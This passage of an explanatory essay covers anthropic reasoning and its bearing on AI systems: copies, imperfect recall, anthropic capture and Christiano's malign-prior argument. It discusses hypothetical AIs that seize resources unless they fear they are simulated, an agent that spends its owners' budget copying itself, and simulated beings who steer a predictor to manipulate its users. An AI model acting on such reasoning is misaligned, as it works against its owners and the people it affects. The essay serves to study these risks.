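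### What is left of the coin-and-copies dispute

Suppose each copy keeps its own winnings. Let c(H), c(T1) and c(T2) be how much a gain or loss to each copy counts, including whatever weight the heads and tails worlds have. A ticket costs x and pays 1 on tails. A policy of buying is then worth:

(c(T1) + c(T2)) × (1 − x) − c(H) × x

This is positive at any price below:

(c(T1) + c(T2)) / (c(H) + c(T1) + c(T2))

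This is the same formula that gave a copy's credence in tails at the outset, except that the weights are now degrees of caring instead of being left unexplained. If all three copies count equally, the highest price for a ticket is 2/3, which matches SIA. If T1 and T2 together count as much as H, it is 1/2, which matches SSA. Two people who agree on the three weights will buy the same tickets, and on the caring view there is nothing else for them to disagree about.

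But credence isn't the same as concern. A reader of Dai's post imagined an altruist who learns that a coin landed tails and is almost certain of it, but still cares just as much about people in the worlds where it landed heads. The reader suggested that a probability also reflects how much she can influence a world. Her actions after seeing tails can't affect people who saw heads, so her choices now depend only on the tails worlds, which explains why she acts as if she were sure of tails. This makes "probability" a mixture of what she values and what she can affect, which will seem incomplete to people who think of credence as a record of how things are.

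Another reader objected that caring about living until tomorrow doesn't mean giving no probability to dying tonight, since someone who did that would see no danger in stepping in front of a bus. The objection confuses wanting an outcome with deciding how much a world counts. A caring measure gives weight to a whole world, including the bad things in it, so a person who wants to live will still give ordinary weight to the worlds where the bus hits her.

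### The losing lottery ticket

Yudkowsky raised the best-known objection in the discussion of *The Anthropic Trilemma*. Suppose he firmly resolves to care only about future versions of himself who win the lottery, and to count only those people as Eliezer Yudkowsky. He still expects to wake up the next day, look at the losing numbers and wonder what went wrong. If he plays a quantum lottery and decides not to care about the losers, almost all of him will still see on the screen that he lost. What he sees next seems to follow a rule that doesn't depend on what he cares about.

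One commenter replied that Yudkowsky can't choose what he cares about. On this view, natural selection made people care about whoever is causally connected to them in certain ways, so announcing a new definition of "me" has no more effect than deciding to be somebody who isn't falling off a cliff. The commenter asked how Yudkowsky's experience would be any different if this were the full explanation.

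The reply does explain why the resolution is a bad idea. Yudkowsky cares today about the people who will hold losing tickets, so by his present values he would be abandoning almost everyone he wants to protect. In the 2014 conversation, the author faced a similar challenge about why he didn't walk into a casino and care very hard about winning. He answered, roughly, that even if he changed his values, the worlds that matter to him now would go no better.

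Treating weights as degrees of caring doesn't explain the words "almost all" in Yudkowsky's claim that almost all of him loses the lottery. He wins in some branches and loses in others, so the claim depends on weighting the branches by their squared amplitudes. If these weights only measure how much he cares about each branch, the claim means that he cares mostly about the losers, but he was trying to say something about what will happen.

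Greaves also gives an evolutionary answer. People who neglected their future selves in branches with large weights left few descendants there, but they may have left many in branches with small weights, where strange priorities happened to help them reproduce. Evolution therefore explains why *we* care in proportion to squared amplitude only if we should expect to be in a branch with a large weight, and the caring measure was meant to replace that expectation.

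### Why does a fair coin land heads half the time?

A reader of *What Are Probabilities, Anyway?* noted that about half his coin flips had come up heads, and asked whether he would have to stop believing that this means anything if he accepted the caring view.

Greaves takes the worry seriously, because many-worlds without weights predicts little more than that every possible outcome happens. If an experimenter gets 600 up results from 900 particles, some branch was bound to contain that result, so it is hard to see how it could support quantum mechanics. She suggests that a caring measure can take the place of chance when we test theories.

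We can see how by treating the test as a choice of policy. Suppose Alice gives equal credence to two branching theories. The first gives up a weight of 2/3 and the second gives it 1/3, and she cares about her successors accordingly. Before measuring one particle, she decides what her successor should pay, after seeing up, for a ticket that returns 1 if the first theory is true. At a price of p, buying is worth:

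1/2 × 2/3 × (1 − p) − 1/2 × 1/3 × p

This is positive for any p below 2/3, so she will bet as if seeing up had raised the probability of the first theory from 1/2 to 2/3, as it would if up were a chance event.

Greaves supports the idea with a Dutch book argument. If Alice changes her credences in any other way when she sees the result, a bookmaker can sell her bets that together lose money on every branch. Greaves admits that the argument doesn't work against someone who refuses to change her credences at all. She also calls the link between caring and evidence a conjecture, and says that whether we should accept many-worlds depends on it.

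Even if the conjecture is right, it explains how Alice should respond to 600 ups but not why she saw them. A defender of the caring view can reply that ordinary probability has the same problem. As *Probabilities Are Not the Right Concept* notes, a 10% chance of rain tomorrow doesn't refer to any tangible fact, since the forecaster has no idea how much quantum randomness affects the weather. But if it rains on a tenth of such days, most of us think the forecaster has got something right about the world. On the caring view, equally careful forecasters in other branches are badly wrong, and we can say only that we care less about them.

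### Is simplicity something we value?

If weights are only values, a person could choose more pleasant ones. One of Dai's readers proposed a "wishful thinking" prior that favours worlds where everything goes well. Dai asked whether he would put all his money into lottery tickets if he were convinced that all possible worlds are real. If not, perhaps he already cares more about simple worlds. The reader thought this was a good point, but added that he had tried wishing for things when he was younger and it had not worked. He took this as evidence about the world he lives in, and treating it as evidence is hard to describe in terms of caring alone.

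Caring less about people because their physics is complicated can also seem unfair, and one critic called it "physics racism". Dai suggested a way of caring about everyone equally that leads to nearly the same weights. It treats each world as an infinite string of bits fed into a universal machine, and spreads concern evenly over the strings. Shorter programs then get more concern because more strings begin with them. A world whose program is 20 bits shorter gets about a million times as much. What counts as fair still depends on the choice of machine.

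Benya (2014), in *I like simplicity, but not THAT much*, tests whether anyone's concern falls so steeply. In the thought experiment, a bell rings and a voice tells everyone on Earth that all mathematical structures exist and none is more real than another. If that is true, some version of you will hear the voice, in a world whose laws contain a special exception. So you could plan to keep working on the possibility that realness comes in degrees, and drop it only after one disorderly event of this kind.

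If describing the exception takes 100 extra bits, strict simplicity weights reduce that world's importance by a factor of 2^100. Under those weights the plan would be silly, because you would act on the correct theory only in worlds that hardly count, but Benya finds it sensible. One strange announcement doesn't seem to make everyone who hears it nearly worthless, so Benya apparently cares about simplicity far less than the universal distribution requires.

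In a comment on Benya's post, Dai explained why the universal distribution can look right even if it isn't what we value. A brain holds a finite amount of information, so any distribution of concern it can store can't differ too much from a universal distribution. An agent using a universal distribution would therefore seem fairly reasonable to us while acting on the wrong values. Dai warned against treating the universal distribution as the standard for what we ought to care about.

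Another reader of *I like simplicity, but not THAT much* objected more generally that adjusting your values can rescue any theory. Suppose you believe a teapot orbits the Sun between Mars and Jupiter. In a large enough universe, infinitely many copies of you live in solar systems that contain one, so you can say that you care mostly about those copies. Or suppose people disagree about which simplicity weights to use, and therefore about what a new particle collider will show. When the result comes in, the losing side can say that they evidently live in a more complicated world than the ones they cared about, and that they never made a prediction.

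The same reader bet that if someone proved there was an objective measure favouring simplicity, the 2014 conversation's author would adopt it in place of his own weights. He agreed, and said he wouldn't multiply the two together. People treat estimates this way, replacing them when they learn the true value, whereas someone who loved simple worlds for their own sake would still have a reason to favour them. His concern for simplicity therefore looks more like a stand-in for an objective measure he doesn't expect to find.

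### Caring about oneself

The weights described so far could be anyone's, but most people care especially about themselves. That preference is hard to formalize for someone who chooses one policy for all her copies. UDT ranks complete outcomes, so a selfish person has to specify which of the people in an outcome is her.

She could pick herself out by her memories and character. This works in ordinary life because nobody else has them. But in the coin-and-copies case, T1 and T2 match the description equally well, so T1 would have to value T2's winnings as much as its own. She could instead pick out one body, but before the toss there is no body in any of the rooms for "me" to refer to. The choice affects how much she will pay for a ticket, as Armstrong's case of Beauty and Snow White showed.

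Selfish values may also fail to last. In Dai's button example, a woman about to split into A and B wants A to press a button that gives A a shorter torture and spares B a longer one, but once A exists, she would rather not press it. If the woman could edit her values before the split, she would make A care about B. Selfish people who can foresee being copied and can change themselves would therefore tend to stop being selfish towards their copies. This doesn't show that selfishness is a mistake, because an A who wasn't edited before the split has no selfish reason to press the button and would resist being edited afterwards.

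People can also be selfish about existence, caring only about what happens if they exist. A woman who wakes only on heads and one who wakes only on tails would then want different policies, even if they had the same character and memories. The commenter who doubted reality fluid saw this as an ordinary conflict of interest that the two could, in principle, settle by bargaining.

Whether identical copies count separately is harder to treat as a matter of preference. Suppose T1 and T2 are both about to experience the same hour of pain. The technician can spare one of them for certain, or take a 50% chance of sparing both and otherwise spare neither. If each copy's pain counts, the options are equally good, because each prevents one hour of pain on average. If identical pains count only once, she should gamble, because sparing one copy achieves nothing when the same experience still happens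 in the other room. The caring view permits either choice, and no fact about the rooms favours one over the other. Many people would say that she owes something to the copy still in pain, however she feels about duplicates.

Some of Dai's readers thought that preferences can't be argued about, except to check that they are consistent. Dai disagreed, saying that he doesn't know what many of his preferences should be and can find out only by looking for arguments and listening to them. If he is right, people can be wrong about the weights even if the weights are values.

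## What follows for AI systems

Unlike the technician or the people she watches over, a program can have many copies. Developers routinely start the same program on thousands of machines, pause it, restore it from a saved state and run it in simulated settings. Several runs can then have exactly the same information, and the weight each run gives the others can affect what it does.

In their 2023 paper on imperfect recall, Tewolde and colleagues give examples of AI systems that lack information they had earlier or have elsewhere. A driving assistant that takes over after the driver makes serious mistakes has to judge how good she is, though it may not be allowed to store anything about her. A system spread over many machines may know something on one machine and not on another. Many users may run the same program in different places, and another agent may simulate it to predict what it will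 do.

*Decision Making under Imperfect Recall* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) adds the example of a medical system that looks for blood donors and has to delete what it learns about unsuitable candidates. It also cites 2025 work by Stephenson and colleagues on inventors, who have to reveal an idea to get funding but risk having it stolen. An AI agent that forgets could make the funding decision instead.

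### Many runs as one player

Game theorists draw a decision problem as a tree, with a branch for each choice or chance event. If the player can't tell some points in the tree apart, those points form an *information set*, and the player must use the same policy at all of them. In the coin-and-copies case, the tree begins with the coin toss, which leads to one decision point on heads and two on tails. All three are in the same information set.

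No copy has forgotten anything, but if we treat all the runs as one player, then on tails that player knows what happened in one room but acts in the other without that knowledge. *Inference by Multiple Identical Observers* (2024) uses the same model for observers in separate cells and for one observer who wakes on several days. It matches each cell to a day, so resetting a program is equivalent to copying it.

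Copying can also give a program a reason to act at random. In an example from the 2023 paper, a company installs a program on many people's phones to recommend content. The phones can't contact the company or each other until the end of the day, and the company wants to learn what people like.

Suppose there are two phones and two kinds of content, A and B, and the company learns something useful only if it can compare them. If the program always picks A, both phones show A and the company learns nothing. If it picks A with probability p, the chance that the phones show different content is:

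2 × p × (1 − p)

The company's chance of getting its comparison is highest at p = 1/2, where it succeeds half the time. With ten phones, the same policy succeeds 99.8% of the time. A single player who forgets nothing never needs to randomise like this, because she can show A first and then B.

The company could avoid the problem by having the program read each phone's serial number, then show A on phones with even numbers and B on the rest. Many problems about identical copies disappear when the copies differ in some harmless way that tells them apart, though this is easier to arrange for phones than for observers in an infinite universe.

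### How hard is it to find the best policy?

Under UDT, an agent chooses the best policy in advance, which is easy with two phones. In general, the value of a policy is a polynomial in the probabilities it assigns to each action, as it was for the phones, and the best policy is the one that maximizes this polynomial. Tewolde and colleagues show that finding it is *NP-hard*, meaning that no known method solves every case without the time growing explosively as the problems get larger. The problem is NP-hard even if all the decisions are in one information set and the game is at most three moves long. There is a fast method for games with a single player who forgets nothing.

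An agent could instead look for a policy that it has no reason to change once it is running. A game in the 2023 paper shows how this can go wrong. A program chooses left, centre or right. If it goes left, it chooses among the same three options again without remembering the first choice. If it goes right, it then chooses X or Y without remembering whether it went left before. The program scores 1 for going right immediately and choosing Y, 5 for going left, then right, then choosing X, and 0 for anything else.

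| Policy | Average payoff | Who would keep it? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Always centre, with X planned | 0 | A causal thirder |
| Always right, then Y | 1 | A causal thirder or an evidential double halfer |
| Left or right with equal probability, then X | 5/4 | Both, and it is the best policy |

A causal thirder following the first policy assumes that it will act as planned everywhere else. If it goes left now, it will choose centre next time, and if it goes right, it will choose X, which pays nothing on that path. No single change improves its payoff, so it keeps the policy and gets 0. An evidential double halfer can change both of its left-centre-right choices together and would abandon this policy. But it can still be stuck with the second policy, because going right is best if it will choose Y, and choosing Y is best if it always goes right.

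The best policy is always acceptable to an evidential double halfer, and any policy acceptable to an evidential double halfer is acceptable to a causal thirder. The reverse isn't true in either case. Deciding whether any policy acceptable to an evidential double halfer reaches a given payoff is NP-hard. Finding a policy acceptable to a causal thirder is probably easier, though still difficult in the worst case.

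Causal thirding also describes what happens when engineers improve a policy gradually by adjusting its probabilities in whichever direction raises the average payoff. The policies that no small adjustment would immediately improve are exactly those a causal thirder would keep. The number of runs matters to the engineers because changing the policy changes what every run does, and they don't need an opinion about which run is which. So this result doesn't show that a waking copy should believe tails is 2/3 likely.

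The 2026 paper tests such methods on 61 problems. In one set, the program plays a version of Battleship in which it remembers its hits but forgets its misses, just as the medical system must forget unsuitable donors. A commercial solver that guarantees the best policy finished only 28% of the problems, all of them fairly small. *Regret matching*, a method from poker research, shifts probability towards actions that would have done better in earlier rounds. One version settled on a policy in 90% of the problems, compared with 72% for the standard method of gradual improvement.

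When the solver finished, the gradual methods usually found equally good policies. But on one random problem with 42,000 decision points and outcomes, the unfinished solver had already found a policy worth 0.69, while the best gradual method reached 0.65. The paper also gives an example in which all the gradual methods end up with an arbitrarily bad policy. An AI system that can't complete the full calculation may therefore have to rely on local reasoning, so the dispute about how to reason locally still matters even if UDT is right in principle.

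### What a wrong rule could do

The mistakes in the ticket problem grow with the number of copies. Suppose the laboratory starts one copy on heads and 1,000 on tails, and all the money still goes into one account. A copy should pay up to 1,000/1,001, or about 0.999, for a ticket, accepting odds of a thousand to one. An evidential copy that uses SIA counts the thousand copies twice and accepts odds of a million to one. It therefore buys at a price of 0.9999, and the account loses about 0.45 per toss on average.

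A worse error would be to treat copying as a way of making good things happen. Imagine an AI agent whose goal is to maximise the share of its future observer-moments in which its project has succeeded. The project has a 1% chance of success. The agent can spend its budget on better equipment, which would raise the chance to 50%, or reserve enough computing power to make itself up to 9,900 runs if the project succeeds. If every run has full weight, the second plan gives:

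success: 0.01 × 9,900 = 99

failure: 0.99 × 1 = 0.99

So 99% of the total weight is on success, and the agent reserves the computers, but its owners see the project fail 99 times out of 100. This is Yudkowsky's lottery trick applied to a budget decision, and the agent could increase the weight on success further by ordering more computers. If the agent weighted itself by mass instead, it might buy heavier machines, even though they would run the same program.

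Choosing a policy in advance doesn't automatically prevent this. An agent that cares only whether the project succeeds will buy the equipment, because that gives a 50% chance of success rather than 1%. But an agent that also values its own enjoyment of success, and adds up enjoyment across copies as Armstrong's rule does for personal benefits, will prefer to make copies. That plan yields 99 units of enjoyment on average, compared with 0.5 for the equipment. Whether this preference is a mistake depends on whether the extra runs add anything of value, which Bostrom and Kent's examples don't settle.

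Published tests of how current language models handle self-locating or copy-based decision problems are hard to find. A researcher could turn the ticket problem into a simple test by varying the price, the number of copies and who gets the money, then comparing the model's purchases with its stated probability of tails. But a model trained on discussions of Sleeping Beauty might give a textbook answer to that problem and reason differently about a server that restarts, so the test would need several unfamiliar versions.

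### Anthropic capture

An AI might also have to weight simulated runs of itself against a real one. Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* discusses *anthropic capture*, in which an AI thinks it might be in a simulation and so tries to behave in ways that the simulators would reward. *Superintelligence 13*, a reading-group post about the book, describes this as one way to limit what an AI will do.

The reasoning can be set out as follows:

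1. The AI's evidence fits both a real run and some number of simulated runs.
2. It gives the simulated runs enough weight to affect its choice.
3. It expects the simulators to reward some behaviour, such as leaving humans unharmed.
4. It values that reward enough to give up what it could gain in a real run.

Suppose the AI could gain 1 by seizing resources if it is in the real world. If it is in a simulation, seizing them gains nothing, but holding back earns a reward of r. There is one real run and N simulated runs, and each simulated run has w times the weight of the real one. The AI should hold back if:

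N × w × r > 1

With 1,000 simulated runs that each have the same weight as the real run, any reward above 0.001 is enough. If the AI instead weights runs by description length and each simulated run has a millionth of the real run's weight, the reward has to be above 1,000. An AI that used UDT could reach the same inequality without assigning any credence to being simulated. If it cared only about resources in the real world, it would ignore simulated rewards no matter how many simulations there were.

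*What if we make it think it's in a simulation?*, on the website If Anyone Builds It, responds to people at AI companies who hope to use this idea by moving an AI through larger and larger simulations, so that it never becomes sure it has reached the real world. The page argues that a capable AI would become sure, partly because the real world has simple laws and contains an explanation of how the AI came to exist.

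The page also includes an objection to the third step. Even if powerful simulators exist, the AI has no particular reason to think they care what happens to humans. They might reward it for the opposite, and it would have to weigh all these remote possibilities against the definite usefulness of the resources humans control. This objection works whether simulated runs have a large or small weight, though evidence about what simulators tend to want could weaken it.

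*Alignment by default*, a LessWrong post, discusses a more optimistic version, in which even a small chance of being simulated leads an AI to spare humanity. A reply in the post points out that other small chances could outweigh this one. Spared humans might build a rival AI. Leaving them their resources might also slow the AI's expansion into space, exposing it for longer to aliens or a nearby supernova. These dangers are smaller for an AI that can quickly take over the whole solar system, so a more powerful AI might be more likely to spare humanity.

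*A testable framework for AI alignment* (2026) proposes giving AI systems a worldview based on the simulation hypothesis. It treats this worldview as a scientific hypothesis rather than a claim about what exists, and describes ways to test whether it makes the systems less deceptive. A successful test would show only that the worldview changes behaviour, because a system could behave well for reasons unrelated to how it weights its copies.

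### Simulators inside a prior

In anthropic capture, an AI changes its behaviour because it might be simulated. Paul Christiano has argued that something similar could corrupt the predictions of an AI that uses the universal distribution. Mark Xu develops Christiano's argument with further examples in *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign* (2020).

*Some problems with making induction benign, and approaches to them* describes a case where this could matter. People give a predictor a sequence of bits from a sensor and ask it to predict the next ones, which will come from a person who has spent a year thinking in a sealed room. An accurate predictor would immediately give the results of that year's thought, and the people asking plan to act on its answer.

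The argument then goes roughly like this:

1. The predictor considers every program that could have produced the bits so far, and gives shorter programs more weight.
2. Some short programs compute whole universes, and intelligent beings evolve in some of these.
3. Some of these beings realise that people elsewhere use the universal distribution to make important decisions.
4. They work out what data such people have, and copy it to an easily described place in their own universe. A short program can read it from there.
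5. Their copy matches the real data up to an important prediction. After that, it continues in whatever way leads the people who trust the predictor to do what the beings want.

These programs needn't be longer than the honest one, even though they include an extra civilisation, because the civilisation doesn't add to a program's length if it evolves from simple laws. The honest program has to specify which of the vast number of places in our universe contains the sensor, while the beings can concentrate on the few places where someone will act on a prediction.

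Nobody knows the real figures, but invented ones show how this could matter. Suppose our universe takes 500 bits to describe and locating the sensor takes another 300, so the honest program is 800 bits long. The beings' universe also takes 500 bits, and finding their output takes 50. If they have to divide their influence equally among 2^100 important predictions, that adds another 100 bits, for a total of 650. The manipulated prediction then gets 2^150 times as much weight as the honest one. If finding the output took 250 bits instead, the honest prediction would get 2^50 times as much weight as the manipulated one.

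Both programs match all the data until the beings decide to interfere, so a good record doesn't show that the predictor is safe.

In *Changing my mind about Christiano's malign prior argument*, Wyeth (2025) explains that he used to think this wasn't really an attack, because reasoning from the universal distribution was correct. If that reasoning implies that one is probably in a simulation and that the simulators will interfere, he thought, we should take this seriously too. He later changed his mind to some extent. His earlier view depends on the distribution's weights being right, which is hard to justify.

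Another objection is that the beings and the predictor each seem to need more computing power than the other, since the beings have to understand the people who use the predictor, and the predictor has to run the beings' whole universe. The universal distribution allows unlimited computation, but a real predictor doesn't have it. Defenders of the argument reply that the beings could learn enough to influence the predictor without reproducing it step by step, just as people often find faster algorithms for the same problem. It is unclear whether such a shortcut exists here.

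The beings might also interfere with each other. If many civilisations push the prediction in different directions, and some support the honest answer, it is hard to say what the predictor will conclude. This isn't very reassuring, because the prediction would still depend on competition between civilisations rather than on what the person in the sealed room will write.

An agent could also refuse to act on suspicious predictions, so that the beings would have no reason to interfere. However, the agent applies its decision theory to a description of the situation that comes from its prior, so if the prior is already corrupt, the agent may not recognise when to refuse.

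The argument is about an idealised predictor that nobody can build. Sterkenburg (2026) notes that researchers have recently returned to Solomonoff induction as a possible way to understand modern deep learning. The comparison may explain why trained networks often find simple patterns, but it doesn't imply that they contain simulated civilisations, which would take far more computation than the networks have.

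### Predicting which computations run

A Solomonoff predictor looks for programs that produce its own inputs, so those programs also have to locate it in any universe they compute. In *Infra-Bayesian physicalism*, Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel instead use hypotheses about the physical world and about the results of computations. A mathematical operation called the *bridge transform* then determines, roughly, which computations the universe runs. The agent is also a computation, so it can look for itself among them.

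This could weaken Christiano's argument. If a hypothesis about our universe doesn't need extra bits to locate a sensor, manipulators can't gain an advantage by saving those bits. It would also remove the incentive to make duplicates just to add weight. In the coin-and-copies case, the universe runs the waking copy's computation whether the coin lands heads or tails, and running it again adds no weight.

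Ordinary probabilities don't work well with this approach, because the bridge transform then implies that more or less every program is always running, much as Putnam's rock seemed to run every mind. For example, if an agent is already certain that 2 + 2 = 4, everything in the universe is consistent with that answer, and there is no clear sense in which one object computes the sum and another doesn't.

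Kosoy and Appel therefore use *infra-Bayesian* hypotheses, which can leave some probabilities open. The agent considers a set of probability distributions instead of a single one, and chooses the policy with the best worst case. As long as it has no definite probabilities for a program's result, it can meaningfully ask whether something in the world depends on that result. It must also leave the probabilities of its own future actions open, so that it can consider what would happen if it chose differently.

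The main difficulty is that the theory requires an agent's preferences to obey a *monotonicity principle*, under which running additional computations can never make things worse. Most people would disagree if one of those computations were a mind in agony. A year after publishing the theory, Kosoy considered this the strongest objection to it, and every solution Kosoy knew of required accepting something philosophically strange.

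## Whether the answer will look obvious once found

SIA, SSA and UDASSA all have consequences that are hard to accept, illustrated by the Presumptuous Philosopher, Adam's deer and the obelisks respectively. Instead of accepting the least bad theory and its consequences, Yudkowsky argues in *Mixed Reference* that nobody has finished the analysis. His argument begins with an example about apples.

### Two kinds of thing, or three

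Yudkowsky thinks that every meaningful statement will eventually turn out to work as some mixture of physics and logic, which he calls the Great Reductionist Thesis. Suppose a table has a pile of two apples and a pile of three, and someone truthfully says that multiplying the two numbers gives six. The statement depends partly on the physical world, because taking an apple away would make it false. It also depends on logic, because there are only five apples on the table and the six comes from arithmetic. To check it, you count the apples, which requires a causal link between them and your eyes, and then apply the axioms of arithmetic.

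To say how likely you are to find yourself in a quantum branch, we seem to need the equation that governs the amplitudes, some mathematics, and a further law about how real each branch is. Yudkowsky adds that this law could apparently just as well have used the power 1.99999 instead of the square. Copies raise the same problem, since making more of them seems to change what people should expect. He doesn't conclude that anthropic questions are meaningless, but they still need three kinds of thing where there should be two, so the problem needs more work.

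He says a finished account must not need a third kind of thing, and must not imply that he should expect his experience to dissolve into the chaos of a Boltzmann brain.

It is hard to meet both conditions. If we drop realness altogether, we may only be able to count copies, and then the second condition fails if most copies are Boltzmann brains. If we add a law that gives more weight to copies in orderly worlds, we reintroduce the third kind of thing. UDASSA seems to do this, because its rule about program length is an extra law about who counts. UDT and the caring view don't need an extra law, but they also don't determine what anyone should expect.

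Yudkowsky wasn't satisfied with UDT when Dai proposed it in the discussion of *The Anthropic Trilemma*. He objected that UDT specifies what to do but not what you will see next, and that it keeps giving weight to logical impossibilities such as 2 + 2 = 5. Dai replied that his version would update on its own calculations, but not on outside information. He also asked why predicting what you will see next should matter to someone who wants a decision theory for an AI, as long as the AI knows what to do. Yudkowsky answered that he cares about what he sees next, so an AI that acts on his behalf has to care about it too.

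### Heat, counterfactuals and free will

Yudkowsky's confidence comes partly from earlier cases in which an extra kind of thing turned out to be unnecessary. *Heat vs. Motion* (Yudkowsky, 2008) discusses the theory that heat is a fluid, called caloric, which flows from hot objects to cold ones. Sadi Carnot used this theory in 1824 to work out the most efficient possible heat engine, when physicists already knew a great deal about motion.

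Suppose a physicist from the future had told Carnot that wherever there is heat there is motion. Carnot could have taken this to mean either that a law of nature connects two separate things, so that fast motion creates caloric and caloric pushes on objects, or that heat and motion are the same thing. If a law connects them, one can still ask why it holds and imagine a world where it doesn't. Someone who can derive the equations for heat from the equations for motion can't coherently imagine such a world, and has nothing left to ask. A law that attaches reality fluid to amplitudes looks a lot like the law that attaches caloric to motion, although the essay doesn't make this comparison.

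The example of counterfactuals is closer to philosophy. We can evaluate "If Oswald hadn't shot Kennedy, nobody else would have" using a causal model of the actual world, even though the sentence seems to describe a universe that doesn't exist. We cut the link between Oswald's shot and its causes, set the shot to "didn't happen", and recalculate everything that depends on it. Physical facts determine whether the model is true, and the answer follows logically from the model. But nobody could give this answer until people invented causal models.

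Naive theories of free will have a third ingredient, called "choices". Yudkowsky warns that simply deleting it leaves a picture of helpless people pushed around by physics. His essay *Reductive Reference* makes the same point about hands. He has hands, and would scream if he lost one, even though they are nothing beyond the particles that make them up.

A finished account of anthropics needn't tell us that realness was an illusion. *Reductive Reference* compares words like "snow" to promissory notes, because we use them to refer to some pattern in the particles that nobody can yet specify. Some words turn out to refer to nothing, either because no such pattern exists or because its supposed features contradict each other. This happened to "caloric" but not to "heat", and nobody knows yet which of them "realness" resembles.

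The fluid theory of heat could also be tested by experiment. The physicist Michael Fowler describes how Count Rumford, who made cannons for the Bavarian army, noticed that boring out a barrel produced heat for as long as the grinding went on. If heat were a fluid stored in the metal, it should eventually have run out. Cosmologists can make some comparable tests of their cut-offs, but nobody has found one for copies of a program.

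### Has anyone predicted this?

These examples suggest that the right answer will make the question go away and will then look obvious. This is an inference, since neither Yudkowsky nor Nate Soares, his colleague at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), appears to have explicitly made that prediction about anthropics. Yudkowsky does say that the equivalence of heat and motion may now seem "too obvious in hindsight".

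Soares has written about a more general idea he calls *deconfusion*, which MIRI's *November 2018 Newsletter* (2018) names as a focus of the institute's research. He means, roughly, becoming able to think about a subject without constantly talking nonsense by accident. At ten, he was confused about how eight plus infinity could still be infinity, as were the best mathematicians of 1700. By twenty he wasn't, because later mathematicians had worked out better concepts that he could learn.

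A commenter on LessWrong applies a similar standard to UDASSA. The commenter feels both that more copies must mean more is happening, and that an identical copy of a friend wouldn't make the world better or change the friend's experience. The commenter objects that UDASSA sides with one intuition without explaining why the other seemed right. The commenter expects the real solution to come from reframing the question, after which the answer will become clear. This is close to predicting that the answer will look obvious, at least to people who have reframed the question.

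But the commenter also thinks that a correct answer can sound odd to someone who is still confused. Suppose a person asks whether she could make murder good by deciding that it was. "No, because murder isn't good" is correct, but it doesn't help with her confusion. So UDASSA might be right even though it feels unhelpful, but the commenter doubts this. The other person in the exchange expected UDASSA to turn out to be wrong but close to the truth, like Newton's theory of gravity. They discussed a bet on one part of this, to be judged in a thousand subjective years.

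### Yudkowsky's odds

When a reader of *Mixed Reference* asked how confident we should be in the thesis, Yudkowsky answered that after about 300 successes, the thesis will very probably succeed the next time but may well fail before the thousandth. Laplace's rule of succession, a standard formula for unbroken runs, gives a 99.7% chance that the next one succeeds, but only about a 30% chance of reaching the thousandth without a failure.

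Someone accused him of cheating by counting every failure as a case that people hadn't worked out yet. He then put the whole project's chance of success at around 50%, where success means that everything reduces to one kind of thing and failure means that reality fluid turns out to be necessary. He gave 95% for anthropics and reality fluid alone, and more than 99% for things that confuse him less.

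The first two figures are consistent only if he expects most of the trouble to come from something other than anthropics. If the project can't succeed without anthropics, he gives a 45% probability to anthropics reducing to physics and logic while something else doesn't. He doesn't say what that something else is likely to be.

The bet has no deadline, and it would be hard to settle. Yudkowsky makes an exception for free will because he can't think of a judge he would accept who doesn't already consider the question settled. Many philosophers would say that free will is still an open question, which also makes it a weaker precedent. Anthropics could easily end up in the same position, with one group calling the problem solved and another saying that the first group answered a different question.

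### Why only two?

Several readers asked why there should be exactly two kinds of thing. One pointed out that nothing in Yudkowsky's argument ruled out experiences as a third kind. Others thought that experience comes first, and that physics and logic are just ways of explaining it.

Yudkowsky conceded in reply that there might turn out to be only one kind of thing, and that his own current model still contained reality fluid, which might never go away. His case for stopping at two kinds is that physics and logic are both "crisp", and none of the proposed third kinds is. A reader suggested that it might be easier to make the third kind crisp than to get rid of it. Quantum mechanics arguably does this already, since a squared amplitude is a precise number, but we still don't know why that number should guide anyone's expectations.

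The charge of cheating is harder to answer. Yudkowsky says the thesis would be false if, for example, people could know directly that God exists through a faculty that no program or set of axioms could capture. But he would count the thesis as confirmed if our universe turned out to allow time travel, because such a universe still has a logical description. He thinks the same is true of almost anything he can imagine a computable AI referring to.

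This makes the thesis very hard to refute. It also fits badly with his bet, because a program could easily represent a formula that gave each world an amount of reality fluid, but he would count that formula as a failure. He accepts basic laws about particles, so he needs some way to distinguish them from a basic law about realness, and "crisp" doesn't obviously provide one.

### Too many obvious answers

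Many people already think the answer is obvious, but they disagree about what it is. One reader of *The Anthropic Trilemma* said the questions become trivial if we distinguish a pattern from its instances, and felt strange having to explain this to Yudkowsky. Yudkowsky replied by asking whether he could then redefine "me" and expect to win the lottery.

Another reader thought the dilemma was easy to resolve, because extra copies within a branch don't increase the chance of experiencing that branch. The reader had also suggested counting copies once if they share a causal history, and separately if they arose independently. Yudkowsky thought this suggestion looked like progress, but asked about copies that see different details and then forget them. The reader was still working on the formal version.

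In the discussion of *Mixed Reference*, someone defended the idea that you shouldn't expect to dissolve into chaos, since expecting it is useless. Their reason was that expecting an experience is just what it feels like when your brain decides to plan for it. A critic replied that this only redefines "expect" so that the problem disappears.

People disagree in the same way about the Born rule. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson, in *The Zen Anti-Interpretation of Quantum Mechanics*, treats the rule as nearly forced once the rest of the theory has singled out squares. The programmer Craig Gidney never found the problem compelling, though he admits that his sense of "of course" is "ultimately subjective". Soares wrote a post in March 2021 called *I'm still mystified by the Born rule*. Two days earlier, someone else had asked in a post whether the Born probabilities are really that mysterious.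 LessWrong's *Born Probabilities* page lists both posts and calls the probabilities an open problem.

We can use the earlier arrow, which represents a particle's state, to illustrate an argument a reader offered Soares. An arrow of length 1 that points along one direction has amplitudes of 1 and 0. If we turn it by 45 degrees, both become about 0.707. Their squares still add up to 1, but the amplitudes themselves add up to 1.41 and their cubes to 0.71. Even with the power 1.99999, the total becomes about 1.0000035. Any power except 2 would therefore make some directions special, but quantum mechanics treats many sets of directions as equally good.

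Soares replied that this was exactly the sort of thought he had been missing, though it didn't feel like the last piece. He recognised a good step as soon as someone showed it to him, which is some evidence that the whole answer will be recognisable too. But the argument doesn't explain why anyone's expectations should follow the squares.

Several incompatible answers have each seemed obvious to someone, so seeming obvious is weak evidence that an answer is right. It remains weak evidence even when the answer seems obvious to everyone. *Heat vs. Motion* imagines physicists announcing tomorrow that heat has nothing to do with motion, and asks whether you could prove them wrong. Most people couldn't, since they believe heat is motion mainly because everyone says so. A better test is whether an answer can be used to show the supporters of each rival view where they went wrong.

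### Slow progress, and a possible choice

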